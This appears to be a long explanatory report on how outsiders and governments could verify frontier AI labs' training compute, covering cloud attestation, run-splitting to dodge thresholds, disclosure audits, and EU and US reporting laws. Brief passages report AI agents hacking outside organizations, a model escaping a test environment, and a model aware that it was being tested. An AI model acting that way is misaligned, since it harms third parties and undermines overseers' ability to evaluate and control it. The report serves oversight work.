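Microsoft's position is more complicated because reporting honestly on either OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt one of its own investments. It rents chips to both companies. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and it belongs to a group of suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock.

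SpaceX has the opposite problem, because its xAI division competes with Anthropic and it might be tempted to exaggerate Anthropic's training. It can learn about the part that runs at Colossus without asking anyone for an attestation. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported before the listing that either side could end their contract on 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic can protect its secrets by training elsewhere and using Colossus to serve customers, but an observer who relied on SpaceX's records would then miss the training run.

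### Three ways to make attestation more credible

The provider could answer one agreed yes-or-no question and disclose nothing else. For Anthropic's delay, the question might be whether any job on its rented machines kept more than 20,000 H100-equivalents working in step for more than three days before January 1. A precise question protects the tenant's secrets and makes it harder for a provider that lies to claim it misunderstood.

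The question put to a cloud provider has to be about what Anthropic's chips did, not whether it had enough of them for a large run, since it plainly does. The answer would depend on power and traffic records, which a tenant can disguise with some effort. A provider that wants to protect its tenant can also give a false one-word answer as easily as a long one.

An outside accountant with access to the provider's logs would make it harder for the provider to lie. A provider with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for each day, and the logs should show each one as rented, idle or under repair. The accountant could compare the totals with purchase invoices and electricity bills. Amazon and Anthropic are both listed companies, so their auditors already examine many of the same payments from opposite sides, and a false record would have to fit both sets of accounts.

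This would work well for finding missing hours but less well for finding mislabeled ones. If a provider recorded a training run as customer inference, the hours and the money would still add up. The accountant would also need the traffic logs and engineers who could interpret them, but those logs come from the provider too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests devices, vetted by all sides, that would copy the data passing between chips and check it against what the developer had declared. These would reduce the need to trust the provider, but engineers still have to develop them.

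Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny wherever a provider and a developer have close ties. They suggest spot checks and a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules like those that keep banks sound. The whistleblower scheme may be the most practical, because it needs no new technology and falsifying a log would probably require several employees to cooperate.

No single cloud provider can account for all of Anthropic's work, so the providers would have to combine their records. If Google's logs showed a large transfer to Amazon, Amazon's logs should show it arriving. Neither provider could hide the transfer by altering its own logs without the other's help. Antitrust law may limit what the providers can tell each other, so they might have to report to a common body. The method is weakest for companies that own their hardware, because a run by Google in its own data centers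 would leave no record with anyone else.

### Splitting a run to avoid notice

Cross-checks are also the main defense against compute structuring, in which a developer splits or disguises a run to stay under a threshold. The term comes from finance, where people break up a large payment so that their bank won't report it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms.

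In the sequential form, the developer trains with one provider, then moves the partly trained model to another and continues. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could use 4 × 10²⁵ at each of three providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and no provider would see a reportable run. Moving the model is easy, since 2 trillion weights at 16 bits each take up about 4 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under an hour.

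In the parallel form, clusters in different accounts train at the same time and periodically combine their results. The developer can also mask a run, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like a service for customers.

Seferis and Fist propose that providers first sort jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. Providers class a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as potential training if it exceeds any one. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold to catch the pieces of a split run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for a threshold of 10²⁶. Software then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs across all providers, combining jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the sum is too large or grows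 too fast, someone inspects the customer.

Masking does little against this method because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the real operations. Splitting a run into stages doesn't help either, since the software adds the stages together. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and would clearly fail only against parallel training with almost no exchange of data. They base this on argument rather than experiment, and their stated assumptions are demanding. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share reports on large jobs, and fewer than ten providers would be capable of frontier training.

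The method also needs low limits. Seferis and Fist want the limit on speed so low that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 1,800 H100-equivalents at 30% utilization, and many ordinary customers rent more. They accept the resulting false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford frontier training. But the largest developers would set off the alarm constantly. Even at 10% utilization, Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours while only answering customers. The method is therefore more useful for finding a developer nobody was watching than for measuring a known rival.

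Parallel training may also be harder to spot than Seferis and Fist suggest. In the experiments they cite, clusters exchanged about 500 times less data than usual, though the models were far smaller than frontier models. At that rate, a cluster training a model with 2 trillion weights in five-second steps would send about 4 terabytes every 42 minutes. They argue that such regular transfers would look suspicious because a training run shouldn't exchange data with the outside. That is true of pretraining at a single site, but reinforcement learning across several buildings also sends out updated weights at intervals, so an innocent run could produce the same pattern.

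Heim and colleagues gave another reason not to worry much about structuring. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were set just above the compute used for current models, a developer would have to spread its next run over more than ten providers to stay below the limit at each. But Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models with one provider without crossing 10²⁶ FLOP. At a threshold of 10²⁵, developers would have more reason to split runs, so detecting splits would matter more.

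Any method that adds up jobs by customer also depends on knowing who the customer is. A developer could rent through an affiliate with a different name, as data center builders do when they apply for permits. Heim and colleagues recommend investigating customers the way banks investigate high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the real owners. Providers could afford that for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips at a time. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a few thousand chips, so a provider would have to investigate many more customers to find one.

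## Compute figures published by developers

A developer, unlike its cloud providers, knows how much compute went into a finished model. It could publish the total in one line of the document announcing the model, and a rival would learn more about the run's size from that line than from any photograph or invoice. Developers used to publish this figure routinely.

### From routine to rare

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Google published a figure about eight times as large for its PaLM model in 2022. Researchers regarded compute figures as part of describing an experiment, like the amount of training data.

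In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Two months later, Google gave no compute figure for PaLM 2. Some companies that let anyone download their models continued to publish compute figures. In 2024, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and at the end of that year DeepSeek reported the chip-hours used to train its V3 model.

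Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, went through a timeline of leading models and found none for which the developer had published a compute figure. For almost all of those from the past year, outside researchers had not managed even a rough estimate. The closest to an exception is Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but this is only an upper limit for an unnamed group of models.

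Ritchie was summarizing *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), an Our World in Data article she wrote with Daniel Bachler and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina. They argue that AI progress comes from more compute and from better methods, which they call know-how, and that outsiders can't tell how much each has contributed. This matters for forecasting because chip factories and power plants take years to build, so progress that depends on compute would eventually slow down. Progress that depends on know-how doesn't face this limit and could leave governments little time to react.

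A rival could use a published compute figure in much the same way. If a developer's new model improved because it was trained with ten times as much compute, the rival can see how to match it and roughly how long the chips will take to arrive. If the improvement came from better methods, the developer could make another large improvement without buying more chips.

Ritchie adds that developers already have to know these totals for regulators and could publish them the same day. Calculating the totals is probably easy, but comparing them would be harder. Kevin Lacker commented on her article that companies count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old chip isn't equivalent to one on a new chip. OpenAI's original reason for secrecy also still applies. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so a published total would show how efficiently its developer trained it. Every competitor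 learned from Anthropic's statement that a company can push the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which a smaller competitor may have wanted to know.

### Estimating a figure the developer hasn't published

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, their utilization and the length of the run, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5. The other ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model itself required:

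training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only these active weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly OpenAI's own figure.

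DeepSeek published enough about V3 to compare the two methods. The model has 37 billion active weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also reported using 2.66 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining. At peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the two figures agree if utilization was about 17%. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but assumed 35% utilization would have estimated about twice the true total.

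Outsiders lack most of these inputs for the leading companies, which keep the number of weights and tokens as secret as the total compute. Analysts must infer a model's size from indirect evidence, such as what the developer earns from running it. Bachler and colleagues warn that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP were off by a factor of 30, the true figure could be as low as about 3 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3 × 10²⁷.

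### Testing an estimate against Anthropic's statement

Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models, which Kaplan repeated in his December 4 post, provided a rare test of such estimates. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, had published a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4 series. Nesov concluded from the statement that these models had probably stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, and revised the guess. The token and compute rows below are calculated from Nesov's other numbers using the formula above.

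| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Nesov cut the number of weights by less than a third and halved the tokens per weight, which reduced the compute estimate by three-quarters. The number of weights affects compute twice, directly and through the amount of data, so a small error in a model's size becomes a larger error in its compute. The estimated number of chips fell only by half because Nesov now assumes 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit numbers.

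The original guess was about four times too high if the revision is right, and at least three times too high if the Opus 4 models really were below 10²⁶ FLOP. That error is well within a factor of 30, but it put the models on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

Anthropic's statement can only correct estimates that were too high. Nesov mentions 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5, one of the large models that may be exceptions. A rival that worries mainly about Anthropic's biggest run should therefore lower its estimate less than the statement seems to suggest. Nesov's guess for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed until January fell from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still fifteen times the threshold.

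No outsider has yet confirmed the statement. Anthropic had some incentive to make it, since the company is asking regulators for a lower threshold and efficient training reflects well on a newly listed business. But evaluators with access to its systems could check the statement, so lying would be a strange risk to take.

### Compute as a sign of capability

Kaplan explains the low totals by saying that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than compute has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis of test results, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 would produce roughly as good a model as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years earlier. A rival that measured a run's compute exactly could still badly underestimate the model if it assumed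 older algorithms.

Kaplan expects the link to weaken further. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, he wrote that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

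Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20,000 H100-equivalents about 97 days, or about 47 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $93 million, about 1% of Anthropic's spending that quarter. A developer could therefore publish the size of such a run and reveal almost nothing about the rest of its work.

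On November 22, Pachocki proposed measuring pretraining loss instead. Kaplan agreed that loss reflects a model's capability much better than training compute does, and he published Anthropic's figures for the first time. But he argued against basing a limit on loss, mainly because it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. The table compares loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests. The two companies measure loss on different data, so their losses are not comparable.

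| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Because a lower loss is better, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". More recent data also show a loose connection between loss and capability. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capability scores (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

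Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate loss too easily. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining, without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on capability tests, it would have to sell a worse model or lie.

He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. His evidence is that, among four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests. He calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

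The most revealing part of the post for a rival may have been three points marked only as internal models and dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored 186.3 on the AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. No satellite image or chip record could have shown that these models existed. However, the post dates them only to the month, and Anthropic revealed the August model more than three months after its date.

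### One model, several honest totals

Even a developer that wants to publish an accurate total has to decide which operations belong to the model. Suppose it pretrains a model, improves it with reinforcement learning, and uses both synthetic data and the answers of a larger teacher model. The quantities here are invented, but the choices are real:

| What the developer counts | FLOP | Running total |
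|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the released model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, including attempts at tasks | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Failed attempts that engineers restarted or abandoned | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The largest total is five times the smallest, and the model crosses 10²⁶ FLOP only when the developer counts discarded training steps. The chips still performed those operations, so power readings and cloud bills would include them. A developer could reasonably leave them out because the released model learned nothing from them, but a rival that compared the lower figure with physical evidence might wrongly accuse the developer of hiding a run.

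If one teacher helps train five smaller models and the developer adds the teacher's full training compute to each model's total, the sum of those totals counts it five times. Leaving it out makes the smaller models seem to have needed very little compute. The same problem arises when models share a pretraining run. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining rather than a new model, in which case its total could include only the extra training or all of the training since the start of Fable 5.

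Anthropic's published figure of "less than 10²⁶ FLOP" includes reinforcement learning. Whether it also includes the compute used to train teacher models could matter more, because Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly by distilling a larger one. If that is right, and Anthropic doesn't count the teacher, the figure covers only the last step of a considerably larger effort.

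Published figures also depend on the unit. FLOP counts operations, while a rival watching a site sees chips and days. In the first two rows of the table, reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the operations. But Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5–20% utilization in that stage. At 5%, against 30% for pretraining, reinforcement learning would take up 60% of the chip-time. Two companies could therefore do identical work and appear to differ widely if one published operations and the other chip-time.

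A developer could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the rows as well as the total. That would reveal more to its competitors about how it trains models, and it would probably be more reluctant to publish each further row.

### Publishing shares of compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, called for "verified compute allocation disclosures". These are regular, independently audited reports of the shares of a company's total compute that went to research, training, customers and other uses.

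Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such disclosures, because a company can break any promise by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. To check a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait, an auditor would have to know that the new model wasn't doing research on any of the company's chips or under a customer's account.

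Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is a weak way to slow AI progress. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company could use all of them at once when it resumed. Other countries might also steal the unused methods. A limit on research compute would slow the discoveries themselves, but someone would have to verify compliance. Anthropic's ability to push the frontier with fairly small runs strengthens this argument, because a limit on run size would not have affected most of its 2026 releases.

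Dean and Larsen published a detailed design a week after Lifland's article. It starts with a log of every workload in the company. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, with pointers to any jobs they started and to the AI agent that launched them, if one did. For customers' requests, the log records the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on it.

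The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human judgment to classify the workloads. The important category is capabilities work, which includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and any inference that supports them. It also includes safety research that makes models more capable. The company counts spare, broken or newly installed chips as idle.

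Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Safeguards (programs that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |

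Dean and Larsen treat the last row as capabilities work, which brings the totals to 66% before and 20% after. The first column puts all research and development at 73% of the compute in use, which is higher than recent estimates for real companies. Financial reports suggest 55–60% of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Dean and Larsen count the company's internal use of its own models as research.

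Every two weeks, the company would publish its shares, methods, conversion ratios between chips, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with those that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

The random sample is a strong check on large lies. If a tenth of the compute in those projects were really capabilities work, the 30 sampled projects would include at least one disguised project 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26% for one report and would rise with each additional report. Someone would still have to recognize the disguised project from the company's own description.

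### Where an audit could fail

Dean and Larsen themselves offer the most detailed criticism of the basic design. They don't think it could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat and would have several ways to do it. The two that worry them most are using compute from outside the company and labeling capabilities work as something else. A company can drift into either without deliberately lying, since a manager whose project might count as safety research has a strong incentive to say that it does. They admit that they can't crisply define the line between safety and capabilities work.

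The customer category may be the best place to hide AI research, because it would grow to half of all compute under the plan. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of what they send, so the log can't include a transcript. A friendly outside firm with such a contract could use a model to do AI research and pass the results back to the company, and the auditor would see the firm as a paying customer.

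Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be impressive, but 6% is a lot of compute at current scales. If it refers to all of a company's compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them, which at 35% utilization would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks. Dean and Larsen also propose capping capabilities work at 15% of compute, and a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%. The error would matter less for their main purpose, because 21% would still be far below the 66% in their example.

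They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect that delay alone to be too short to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A, under which authorities would monitor every cluster large enough to matter. In the thread that backslashN started, a user called 2001zhaozhao replied that Anthropic's low totals make covert projects easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Allocation disclosures can also miss covert projects, because they cover only companies that agree to make them.

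An auditor also has to find out how many chips the company has in total, because a perfect log of 90% of them would be of little use if the other 10% were training a model. Purchase records, cloud invoices and satellite images could help, since they come from outside the company.

The published shares would also be a poor way to check when a particular run began. If Anthropic started pretraining in December instead of January, it could take the chips from experiments, leaving capabilities research's share unchanged. The auditor could easily find the start date in the log, which has the time and code of each job, but a competitor reading the report would need the auditor to disclose it.

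Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute figures through a channel where false reports are punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, and employees could deceive executives, but a chief executive who personally faces the consequences would probably order a thorough internal check before signing. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

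### What companies have begun

Anthropic has come closest to this kind of disclosure, and it started before the AI Futures Project made its proposal. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that in mid-September 2026 the company proposed three measures for tracking the pace of AI development: how it allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three and said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down.

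A company's snapshot of itself provides much less assurance than an audited report every two weeks. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators who would monitor the figures, which could make the exercise resemble Dean and Larsen's design. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these evaluators would be freer to publish their conclusions than their evidence.

OpenAI has also committed to resident evaluators, according to 机器之心, and started the exchange of loss figures. Loss curves don't show how a company divides its compute, and neither would the regime that Kaplan prefers. It would combine capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those relate more directly to what people fear than a percentage of chip-hours does, but a company can withhold its best model from a test,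 and only someone who knows how its chips have been used could be confident that no better model exists.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute in their stock market listing documents, where false statements carry legal liability. These disclosures are the closest thing so far to a report with legal force, but the figures cover months rather than weeks and combine experiments with final runs. Anthropic has been a listed company since November, so it could report how it divides its compute in its quarterly filings, where a false figure would expose it to action by regulators and lawsuits from shareholders.

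## Compute reports held by governments

A developer that publishes its training compute in a financial filing reveals it to competitors as well as investors. If it reports the figure to a government instead, competitors don't see it, but officials could tell them whether the developer is keeping a promise. This works only if the developer reports the run, somebody checks the report, and the agency gives rivals an answer they can rely on. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have written reporting laws to protect the public rather than to reassure competitors, and none of them covers all three steps.

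### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to creating a federal register of training runs. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the government about the work, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Owners of clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit speed, also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would have been under that threshold, but its owner would still have had to report a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

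By October 2024, companies had told the Commerce Department about their plans to train powerful models and about the clusters they owned, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Commerce had just proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Companies would have reported their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and the department could have sent follow-up questions. Officials would have had long notice of a run, although a quarterly report would not by itself have shown the week it began. Commerce never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

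OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably one of the few models large enough to fall under the order. If OpenAI reported the run, the report did not help outsiders, who had to estimate the run's size partly from satellite images.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this, but must still notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

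The duty to report a crossing in advance matters because, if the notice period began only when a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice could arrive after most of the training. At 35% utilization, a run on all of Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 hours and reach about 2.5 × 10²⁶ within two weeks. Developers reserve chips long before a run of that size, so they should normally notify the Commission before it starts. The date of the notice then shows when the developer settled on a plan, which may be months before training begins. Anthropic could have notified the Commission of its next model in November whether or not it meant to wait until January.

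The Act also requires the developer to keep technical documentation that states the model's training compute and training time, and to provide it on request. It is the only law discussed here that makes a developer record a run's compute for a government.

The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. It would not apply to a model that a company trained and released only in China, as Kumar and Manning point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Its coverage is also uncertain for unreleased models, which would matter most to a company that feared being overtaken by a rival. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, and according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a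 test environment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these duties for another year. In the meantime, its AI Office received information from developers and held technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission still describes as its "first tool of choice". Since August 2, 2026, the office has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

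The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. The office also opened a whistleblower channel that might bring in evidence of an unreported run.

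Since then, the Commission has publicly focused mostly on what models did rather than on how much compute went into them. In September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

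The AI Office has few people to check reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. An office that learns of a publicized hack this way is unlikely to notice on its own when a developer leaves a run out of its filings.

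### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature. PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation, says these summaries are due every three months or on another written schedule. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone's life is in danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

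None of these documents has to include a run's compute use or dates. The state would learn that a company had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP only indirectly, when the company began to comply with the law. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report with the release date, languages and intended uses, most of which a competitor could learn by trying the product. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full versions for five years, and these might help an investigator reconstruct a run long after it finished.

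New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law and gave rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

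The statement lists the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, its owners. It resembles a business registration more than advance notice of a training run, and a developer that had already filed one would probably not have to mention its next run. The department might be able to ask for more, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. If that authority extends to compute, a rule requiring the size and start date of each run above 10²⁶ FLOP would make the statement far more useful for checking a pact between developers.

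| Regime | Who reports | When | Must the developer record the run's compute? | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Companies training or planning models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Continuously, or quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce could ask for it | Mostly other federal officials |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP offered in the EU | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will | Yes | National authorities, and the public through a list of models |
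| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days after an incident, and every three months for risk summaries | No | The governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government, for incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same developers | 72 hours after an incident, and before a large developer starts work in the state | No | Depends partly on the department's rules |

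### Washington's voluntary arrangements

Congress has not replaced the 2023 order. The Trump administration has instead arranged to test models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. These tests show officials what a model can do, but not when the developer trained it or how much compute the training took.

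On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board that receives their reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

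The accord adds an outside check that the state laws lack, but the auditor reports to the audited company's board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and gives neither the government nor competitors a compute figure. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go further by requiring testing and auditing, embedding evaluators in each company, and limiting the speed of progress. The evaluators could check the compute a developer reported against its job logs. The law would still have to specify what the evaluators, or the agency they reported to, could tell other developers.

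### What an agency may tell a rival

Officials generally can't pass a developer's reported compute figures to a competitor. The 2023 US executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes it a crime for officials to publish information that a company has supplied in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. In the EU, the Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and can share them with regulators in other countries only under a confidentiality agreement. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lists the officials who may receive them.

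A bare confirmation is easier to justify. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, as long as it protects trade secrets, so EU legislators evidently thought it could usually name a model without harming the developer. Confirming a model still in training is harder to justify, because its existence may be a secret. In September the Commission would not say which released versions were available in the EU, so it seems unlikely to volunteer anything about unreleased ones.

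A rival would learn much less from a confirmation than from a compute figure. If the Commission said that Anthropic had notified it of a new model that crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the training run could be anywhere from just over 10²⁵ FLOP to a hundred times that. If the Commission said it had received no notification, Anthropic might have no such run, but it might also have decided not to offer the model in the EU, concluded that the duty did not yet apply, or broken the law. A statement that a run had used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would show that it was below an agreed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would also reveal Anthropic's training efficiency to competitors.

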